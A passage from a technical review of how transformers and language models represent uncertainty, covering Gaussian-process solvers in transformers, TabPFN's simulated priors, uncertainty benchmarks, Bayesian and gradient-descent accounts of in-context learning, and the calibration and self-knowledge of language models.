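Kang and colleagues proved that a transformer can calculate this mean and variance: they wrote down weights that do so. The difficult step is the matrix inverse, which differs for every dataset. Their network approximates it with an iterative solver that runs one update per layer. It uses a simplified form of attention in which the kernel determines how much weight each training point gets.

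1. The first layer gives every training point's token its similarity to the new input.
2. Each later layer updates two running estimates, one for the mean and one for the reduction in variance. The update is u(x) ← (1 − ησ²)u(x) + η Σ κ(xᵢ, x)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ)), where η is a step size. For the mean, v is the list of outputs y, and for the variance it is the list of similarities k.
3. After the last layer, the network reads off the mean and subtracts the estimated reduction from κ(x, x) + σ².
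4. A small feedforward network converts the mean μ and variance τ into a score for each range of outputs. For a range with midpoint m, the score is mμ/τ − m²/2τ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that approximate the normal curve.

In the example with one training point, four updates with a step size of 0.5 take the variance estimate from 1.25 to 0.93, 0.81, 0.77 and then 0.75. Each update leaves 37.5% of the previous error, so the estimate approaches 0.738. In general, the error from the solver shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Using more, narrower ranges reduces the error from dividing up the curve.

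### What the trained networks learned

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so Kang and colleagues also trained networks on simulated Gaussian processes. As predicted, the networks' distributions came closer to the exact ones with more layers and more ranges.

These networks had little freedom to find another method, however, because they kept the kernel-based attention and the pattern of zero and nonzero weights from the construction. The researchers also hard-coded the conversion from mean and variance to probabilities, apart from two learned scaling factors. The experiments show that training can find good values within this design, but not that TabPFN, or any ordinary transformer, computes its variance with such a solver. Kang and colleagues leave that question open.

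A network that works like this solver could fail on datasets larger than those in training. Suppose the single training point in the example appears ten times, with fresh noise each time. The attention sum is then ten times larger, which makes a step size of 0.5 too big. Each update multiplies the error by about −4, so the estimate overshoots by more each time. If the network instead divides the sum by the total similarity, the error at the training points roughly halves with each update.

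Kang and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 64 to 128 points and tested them on datasets of 40 to 200. As predicted, the error rose sharply outside the training range without normalization but stayed stable with it.

Normalization does not remove the need for depth, because the equations become harder to solve as points accumulate. For the RBF kernel, the number of layers that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The researchers present this as a property of their simplified construction, not a law for practical networks. In one experiment, they trained normalized networks with 16 inputs per point on datasets of 64 to 256 points:

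| Layers | Coverage of 90% intervals, 256 points | Coverage of 90% intervals, 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 89.7% |

Training on a wider range of dataset sizes also helped. Depth mattered less for functions that varied more rapidly. On these, even an eight-layer model achieved 89.6% coverage with 1,024 points.

In these tests, the kernel and noise level were the same in training and testing. When the researchers drew them at random from nine combinations, coverage of the 90% intervals stayed between about 89% and 90%, but the 50% intervals covered 56% to 60% of outcomes. The hard-coded final step probably explains this. The correct distribution is a mixture of normal curves with different widths, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single normal curve with the same variance, so the single curve's 50% interval is too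 wide.

Depth may matter less in other settings. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) found that for linear regression with a normal prior, several layers of linear attention do no better than one if the total amount of information passed between tokens is the same. Their inputs had the same covariance in every prompt, so a network could store it, whereas Kang and colleagues' solver has to handle a new G each time. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that 12 of TabPFN-3's 24 layers gave almost the same classification scores on clinical data as all 24 (0.841 instead of 0.842 on a diabetes dataset, for example). That test did not cover the predicted intervals, where Kang and colleagues found the benefit of depth.

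### Regions without nearby observations

Kang and colleagues also tried their approach on house prices in Sacramento, California. They fitted a Gaussian process to the real prices, trained a 32-layer network on data simulated from the fitted process, and gave the network the real houses as context. The network's mean and its 5% and 95% quantiles closely matched those of the Gaussian process across most of the map, but not in regions without nearby houses.

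The cause is unclear. Queries far from every training point may have been rare in the simulations, in which case errors on them would have barely affected the average loss. Normalization could also contribute. In the construction, the update for a new input multiplies the previous estimate by 1 − ησ²/s, where s is the input's total similarity to the training points. If s is 0.01 in the earlier example, this factor is −11.5, and the repeated updates diverge. The trained network may have learned to avoid this divergence.

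Whatever the cause, the mismatch occurs where epistemic uncertainty is greatest. A test on held-out houses could easily miss it, since most houses have neighbours. The comparison also measures only how well the network imitates a Gaussian process, not how accurately the process describes house prices.

### Real inputs with simulated outputs

Simulated inputs are usually tidier than real ones, but real outputs come without correct probabilities. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real tables and replaced the outputs with simulated ones. They combined the tables with three priors (Gaussian processes, Bayesian trees and Bayesian neural networks), four kinds of noise and two ways of choosing the training rows to make 312 tasks. Because they knew the prior and the noise, they could obtain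 a reference posterior by conditioning on the training rows.

They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss that a model should expect, under the reference posterior, from not knowing the true function. For squared error, this is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the posterior mean. In the example with one training point, if the observed output is 1, the posterior mean is 0.64 and the posterior variance is 0.49. A model that predicts 0.64 then has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.49, and one that predicts 0 has 0.49 + 0.64² = 0.90. If the function's true value happens to be 0, the second model makes no error, but the data gave no reason to expect that.

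Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods that output separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates. The main score was the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the correct values, which is 1 if the method ranks all inputs correctly. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The same two methods, both of which use Gaussian processes, performed best for each of the three priors.

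Every method's epistemic estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than they followed the full expected extra loss. The methods could therefore detect a shortage of data to some extent, but they tended to miss errors in their own predictions, such as the confident errors a model can make when it is too simple to fit the data.

The known answers also help to interpret correlations between the two estimates, such as the one Aldomà and colleagues found in their ensemble. In the semi-synthetic tasks, the correct posterior variance and noise variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so accurate estimates should be somewhat correlated. The estimates from a neural-network ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, but those from one tree-based method had a correlation of 1.00, meaning they ranked the inputs identically.

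Researchers often test epistemic estimates by checking whether they are higher for unfamiliar data. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. The resulting ranking of methods agreed well with the main benchmark when the red wines lay far from the training data, but the agreement was weak or absent when the red and white wines were at similar distances from it. In the similar-distance comparison, ensembles detected red wine best, although the two leading methods in the main benchmark tracked the correct uncertainty about white wines far better.

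The benchmark covers only regression, and none of the 17 methods is a prior-data fitted network. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose error bars were all ten times too small could still score 1. Running TabPFN on these tasks and comparing its full distributions with the reference would show how closely it approximates the right posterior when the outputs come from a prior it did not train on.

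Khorasani, Chen and colleagues took a related approach to images in *What Lies Beneath the Curve?*, using generative models with computable probabilities to obtain the exact chance of each label for realistic images. As the training set grew, the epistemic part of the error kept shrinking even after the total loss levelled off. If randomness in the labels accounts for 0.5 nats of loss, cutting the epistemic part from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total by less than 2%, which is easy to miss without the exact probabilities for comparison.

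### Why transfer works better for tables, and where the prior matters

The evidence that simulated training carries over is stronger for tables than for language because researchers can test it directly. People apply the simulation-trained network itself to real tables, so its coverage there measures the transfer. With language, researchers usually study a small network and draw conclusions about a much larger one trained on different data. Tables also fit the simulations' format, with separate rows, a marked output column, and one recorded outcome for each test row. Ordinary text rarely separates evidence from questions so clearly, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

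Good average coverage across many tables doesn't guarantee that the simulated prior suits each one. Suppose a network has learned the Gaussian process from the earlier example perfectly, with a prior variance of 1, but the real functions have a variance of 4. After one observation with a similarity of 0.8, it predicts a variance of 0.74, but its expected squared error is 1.89. Its 90% intervals would cover only about 70% of outcomes. A network trained on many different scales could correct for this as it received more rows, but with few rows it would have to rely on the prior.

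Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since coverage errors tended to be larger for datasets with fewer training rows or fewer rows per column. But this is weak evidence, because datasets with fewer training rows also had fewer test rows, which makes the measured coverage noisier.

Developers think the choice of simulations strongly affects performance. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed its prior to include more tables with many columns, categories with many possible values, and test rows from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital. The new version predicted better in these cases, but it was also about four times larger and had other design changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. In *Mitra-v2*, Kong (2026) credits a wider mix of synthetic data for the strong benchmark results of a competing model from Amazon. *Tabular Foundation Models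 for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes Real-TabPFN, a TabPFN variant that continues its training on real tables.

In one benchmark, Prior Labs found that carefully tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still predicted best for new groups, later time periods and very large tables. But on tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives for new groups and later periods. These comparisons measured predictive performance, so they don't show whether the intervals keep their stated coverage when a model trained on one hospital's patients is applied to another's.

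## Testing conclusions from artificial tasks on language models

Researchers have tested whether several conclusions from small artificial tasks hold for language models. The most detailed tests concern the claims that in-context learning is Bayesian inference and that it is gradient descent.

### Inferring the concept behind a document

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt stated that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability after "Marie Curie was". Nobody had deliberately trained it on such lists. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that models learn this skill from ordinary documents. Each document has a hidden concept that stays the same throughout, such as the format of a short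 biography, where a name leads to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from earlier ones, and it can make the same inference from examples in a prompt. The concept is a latent task, so the log-loss theorem applies.

But prompts differ from training documents. A biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such improbable joins between examples could lead the model to infer the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the most likely prediction still becomes correct as examples accumulate, provided that each example contains more evidence for the right concept than a join can cancel. Suppose each example is eight times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each join favours the rival by at most two to one. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept by at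 least four, and five examples multiply them by at least 1,024. If each example were only 1.5 times as probable under the right concept, the odds could shrink with every example. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

The theorem assumes that the network has learned the training distribution perfectly. It also covers only which answer is most likely, not whether that answer's probability is right.

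To test the idea, the researchers generated about ten million tokens of artificial documents, each from one of five hidden Markov models that served as the concepts. Networks trained on these documents learned from examples in a prompt and did better with more examples and with longer ones. The table shows their accuracy with 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 symbols.

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
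|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

The LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers but was much more accurate on prompts. Loss on ordinary documents therefore doesn't determine how well a network learns from examples.

In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept. It also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, as one would expect from a predictor that had memorized a pool of five tasks. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-3 is also sensitive to order. This similarity makes the artificial task a better imitation of GPT-3, but sensitivity to order fits poorly with the Bayesian explanation, because the order of independent examples gives almost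 no information about the concept.

Hahn (2023) objected in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* that an unstructured set of hidden Markov models leaves out compositionality, the way speakers build new sentences by recombining familiar operations.

### The martingale test

In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested the Bayesian claim on six language models: two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They checked for the martingale property, which requires that a model's own samples do not shift its predictions on average. When the order of the data carries no information, every Bayesian predictor has this property, whatever its prior, so they didn't need to know what prior a model had learned.

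In the main experiment, the prompt contained 50 flips of a coin whose probability of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each model generated many continuations of 25 or 100 flips. The researchers checked whether the average result stayed the same throughout the continuations, and whether each generated flip was as closely related to a distant later flip as to the next one. They compared both measures with the 95% interval for an exact Bayesian predictor.

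Most models stayed within the interval on continuations of 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside it for two of the three coins. Deviations were more frequent on continuations of 100 flips.

Falck and colleagues did not count failures on long continuations as decisive, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each flip, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. But they also found failures on short continuations in two other tasks. In one, the prompt contained 100 numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over the next 50 numbers. GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian prediction in other versions of the task. The other task described in words 80 patients, who had a disease with probability 0.7 if they had a symptom and 0.3 if they did not. Both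 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian predictor.

The researchers also used the spread of results across continuations to measure how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the prompt grew. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the correct rate.

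Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but their results rule out only exact Bayesian inference that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant. Order may matter in the text a model is trained on, and exact inference can fail the martingale test when it does. In the earlier example of a machine with red and green lights, the observer gives red a probability of 0.47 for the next light but 0.45 for a light in the distant future, because the machine may change state in between. If people avoid long runs when they write down imaginary coin flips, the correct predictions for such text would drift too. It is very hard to test whether the models do Bayesian inference with a prior in which order matters, since nobody can write down the prior for ordinary text.

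### Comparing predictions with a known coin

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of open models released in 2023 and 2024 with the correct probabilities for biased coins. With no example flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even if the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even after 100 they did not fully match the coin's bias.

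The researchers then used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. The ordinary Bayesian rule, which gives every flip equal weight, did not fully explain the models' predictions. A better fit came from a modified rule that multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so older flips gradually lose weight. The total weight of all the flips never exceeds that of 1/(1 − γ) new flips.

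| Model | Fitted γ | Maximum total weight of past flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11 flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8 flips |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2 flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2 flips |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 flips |

The fitted values only weakly support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors, not from faulty updating. A poor prior matters less as flips accumulate, but the error from forgetting persists. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, an estimate with γ = 0.88 would keep fluctuating by about 10 percentage points, however many flips the model had seen. An estimate that weighted 100 flips equally would typically be off by about 4 points. Still, forgetting is sensible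 when the coin may change, as it did in these sequences.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used coins whose chance of heads stayed fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%. They showed 100 flips, one at a time in a conversation, to seven open models from 2024 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 1/2, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

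A poor prior of the kind Gupta and colleagues describe can't explain the overshoot, because with a Beta prior, the standard choice for coins, the Bayesian estimate always lies between the prior mean and the observed frequency. Smaller models also sometimes gave visibly different predictions when they received the same flips in a single prompt.

In another task from Samanta and colleagues, models received up to 50 film ratings from a viewer of one of four types, then predicted the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. The log-loss theorem does not separate these two abilities, because a network that minimises log loss must both infer the latent task and use it correctly.

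### What approximate inference costs

Defenders of the Bayesian account reply that failing an exact test does not show that the approximation is poor. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured violations by how much they raise the log loss. They proved that the average excess loss over different orderings of the same examples consists of the excess loss of the averaged prediction and the additional loss from using a single ordering instead of the average.

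For example, suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 for one ordering of the flips and 0.7 for another. The average prediction is exactly right, so the first part is zero. Using only one ordering increases the loss by 0.03 bits per flip on average. The model fails a test that requires identical predictions for every ordering, but its predictions are still useful.

With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B, two open models from 2024. The excess loss was about twice as large for sequences of four symbols. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies, especially with few examples. For instance, the models assigned some probability to symbols that had not yet appeared.

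For a fair coin, an excess of 0.020 bits corresponds to a predicted probability about 8 percentage points from the correct value. After 256 flips, an ideal forecaster loses only about 0.003 bits per flip from not knowing the bias exactly. The 7B model therefore predicted about as well as an ideal forecaster that had seen roughly 30 flips, and the 14B model about as well as one that had seen 50. That accuracy is good enough for many purposes, but not for measuring how much uncertainty about the coin remains.

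In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether training could reduce violations of the martingale property. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that its early predictions matched the ones it made after generating several answers. This greatly reduced the violations, but had mixed effects on calibration. On common-sense questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.067 in the best version. On science questions, another version raised it from 0.125 to 0.194.

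The 2026 retests therefore suggest that language models approximate Bayesian updating in simple tasks, but with substantial and sometimes systematic errors. They cover only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they do not settle how the strongest current models behave.

### Prompts outside the training distribution

The log-loss theorem constrains predictions only for sequences that can occur in training, but people often give language models prompts unlike anything in the training text. In small-scale experiments on this problem, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues found that transformers were less likely than exact Bayesian inference to put almost all their confidence in a single latent task (*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, 2025).

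This resembles tempered Bayesian inference, which weakens the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. If a prompt favours one of two tasks by 100 to 1, ordinary inference from equal priors gives the other task a probability of 1%. With a power of one-half, the odds become 10 to 1, and the other task's probability is 9%. Weakening the evidence can help when neither task is correct, as with the regression weight of 0.5 that was missing from the pool of +1 and −1.

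Transformers also succeeded on some prompts for which the posterior does not exist. These prompts have zero probability under every training task, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The transformers could still combine familiar parts in new ways. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalized form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this behaviour.

A Bayesian could still explain it with a broader prior that includes the new combinations. But that prior would have to come from the network's design or the way it learns, since the training data do not supply it. Regression networks above the task-diversity threshold raise the same problem.

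### In-context learning as gradient descent

The rival explanation of in-context learning is that a transformer performs a calculation similar to gradient descent, the method normally used to change a network's weights during training, on the examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the evidence from regression tasks. Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers can emulate gradient descent and ridge regression, and von Oswald and colleagues showed that trained networks approximate gradient descent and can learn more advanced versions of it.

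The simplest case needs only one layer of linear attention. Suppose the task is y = wx and the current estimate of w is 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

w = η × (average of xᵢyᵢ)

where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then η times the average of yᵢ(xᵢx). Linear attention can calculate this directly, because it compares the new input with each earlier one and uses the result to weight the outputs. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the average of xᵢyᵢ is 5. A step size of 0.2 gives w = 1, halfway to the correct value of 2, and a step size of 0.4 reaches it exactly. The one-layer network that Zhang and colleagues analysed makes a step of this kind, with a step size fixed by the variance of the training inputs.

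These results show that some transformers can perform gradient descent, and that networks trained on regression examples may learn to do so. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish these findings from the much stronger claim that putting examples in a language model's prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them. The findings do not imply that claim, because language models train on ordinary text, not on long series of regression problems.

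The researchers' clearest argument is that a gradient step averaged over all the examples gives the same result in any order, while in-context learning depends on the order. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in its prompt in ten different orders, its output varied more than it did after fine-tuning on the same examples. In further tests, in-context learning and fine-tuning also changed the output probabilities in different ways.

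Shen and colleagues also object that the weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand don't resemble a real model's. In a network the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. This argument is weaker, because rotating a network's internal coordinates could fill in the zeros without changing its output.

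Other researchers had supported the strong claim by measuring how similar the internal effects of prompting and fine-tuning are. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained models score at least as high on these measures as trained ones. High scores are therefore not evidence that a model learned gradient descent. Fine-tuning also differs from prompting in that the update to a lower layer depends on the layers above it, while a transformer reading a prompt passes information only upwards. A variant of gradient descent with the same restriction resembled in-context learning more closely.

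The strong claim therefore failed for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model or its most obvious parts. These experiments did not test whether a language model performs gradient-like updates on a smaller model encoded in its activations, which is closer to what the regression networks do. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis, and *Learning without training* (2025) still calls the nature of in-context learning a central question.

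Even if the weaker claim is true, it does not explain where a model's uncertainty comes from. A few gradient steps produce an estimate of w but no error bar. To produce an error bar, a transformer would need an additional calculation, such as the second running estimate in Kang and colleagues' solver.

### Two findings that carried over

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen et al., 2024) analysed a simplified model that chooses between a predictor based on the prompt and one based on stored information. It tested the resulting predictions on small transformers and then on Gemini Nano, one of Google's smaller language models. The conclusions carried over to Gemini Nano, which showed similar in-context and in-weight behaviour when fine-tuned on different collections of natural-language prompts. But because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, this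 is weaker evidence about how the two kinds of learning develop during ordinary pretraining.

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) started from an artificial task and found a similar pattern in a language model. Each sequence in the task mixed segments from several time series. Each series was a list of five-dimensional points, and a fixed rotation or reflection turned each point into the next. A label marked the start of each segment, and the meaning of the labels changed from one sequence to another.

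When a series resumes after an interruption, only the label shows which series it is, so the network needs the label to predict the first point. After seeing that point, it can instead identify the series by checking which earlier series the point fits. A small transformer learned to predict the second point well before it learned to predict the first, which surprised the researchers because using the label seems easier to a person. They removed connections from the trained network to find the ones that mattered for each prediction, and found separate circuits for the two points.

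Daniels and colleagues then examined training checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, on a translation task with examples in the prompt. OLMo also learned to continue a translation before it learned to start one correctly. This supports the idea that a language model uses different mechanisms at different points in the same answer. If so, calibration on the first token of an answer may poorly predict calibration on the rest. They did not test this, since they trained the small network on squared error, which does not require it to express uncertainty.

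### Many wordings and stated confidence

In most artificial tasks, each possible answer is a single token or number, whereas in ordinary language one answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.2, its confidence that the answer is Paris is 0.8, but no single reply has that probability. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in an answer by sampling many replies and grouping those that mean the same thing, or by asking the model to state its confidence.

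These methods can give different results. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that when a prompt states that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, models can repeat that figure correctly but assign different probabilities when they generate flips. The log-loss theorem applies to the probability of the next token. In "I'm 80% sure", the number is part of the text, so the best prediction under log loss is whatever number a writer would probably have put there. Learning from text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

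SimpleQA gives one measure of calibration over meanings, because graders judge whether a short answer is correct and ignore its wording. Hu and colleagues report that in the original 2024 study, every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Stated confidence was therefore miscalibrated, but this result doesn't show whether the frequencies of sampled meanings were miscalibrated too.

### How post-training changes calibration

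Before releasing a chatbot, developers post-train it on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. These rewards do not necessarily favour correct probabilities. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if the model gets one point for each correct answer, sampling A and B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.52 points on average, while always answering A scores 0.6. The reward therefore favours always answering A, which makes the model appear certain even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

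Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration, and that each stage of post-training can reduce the variety of a model's output. For example, GPT-4o (2024) chose 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration depends partly on what the reward measures, since rewarding models for expressing uncertainty reduces overconfidence, though it does not eliminate it.

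The coin experiments give mixed evidence. In Falck and colleagues' tests, the larger GPT-3 followed the martingale property better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason, but the models also differed in other ways. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of the same models and found that instruction tuning made Llama and Gemma discount old flips faster but made Mistral discount them more slowly. Instruction-tuned models also responded better when the prompt stated the coin's bias.

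Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested whether models can identify which of their own answers are right. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their main measure, d′, is 0 if a model says it knows the answer equally often when its answer is right and when it is wrong, and about 1 if it separates the two cases moderately well. The percentages below follow from their reported rates.

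| Model | Claimed to know answers it got right | Claimed to know answers it got wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after special training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The three commercial models, all from late 2025, indicated that they knew the answers to most of the questions they got wrong. Gemini's self-reports still matched its performance on 91% of questions, mainly because it answered 93% correctly and nearly always indicated that it knew the answer. A model can therefore have a high match rate even when its self-reports are poor at separating the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

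To improve a small model's self-knowledge, Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of it, then moved its weights towards the copies that answered trivia questions correctly and reported accurately what they knew. As a check, they taught a model fictional facts before training its self-knowledge on real trivia alone. The model also became better at reporting which fictional facts it knew, so it had not simply learned which familiar topics are easy.

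### Training judgement on dice and jars

Synthetic cases can also be used to train models' judgement about real questions. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested whether models would decline to predict outcomes nobody can reliably predict, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could predict, search for more information or decline.

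Twelve leading models made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, but 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a separate comparison, models made predictions in 36.8% of cases with a panel of invented figures, 37.6% with real figures and 24.5% without a panel. Most models could recognize that the questions were unpredictable. When they first had to classify whether a question was predictable, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and then almost never made a prediction. A model that can distinguish chance from ignorance therefore does not necessarily use that distinction when it answers, just as it does not necessarily use the information that probes recover from its activations.

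Aggarwal then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. After this training, the model no longer made predictions on any of the 40 original market questions. The improvement carried over to cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather, although none of these appeared in training. The model had not learned to decline everything, because it still answered questions that the same panels could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value.

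The model might have learned a simpler rule, because every unpredictable question in the new domains contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did. Aggarwal built another test in which answerable questions also referred to the future. The model still distinguished the two kinds, which is evidence against the simpler rule. The weather result is less convincing because forecasts ten days ahead have some skill. A model that gives a 24% chance of rain may be well calibrated, but the test counts its prediction as a mistake.

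The new behaviour also depended on the response format. It held when the model could reason before deciding, but not when it had to answer immediately. In one training run with a modified recipe, the model made a prediction for all 48 unpredictable questions in a test that required immediate answers, and gave each prediction a probability.
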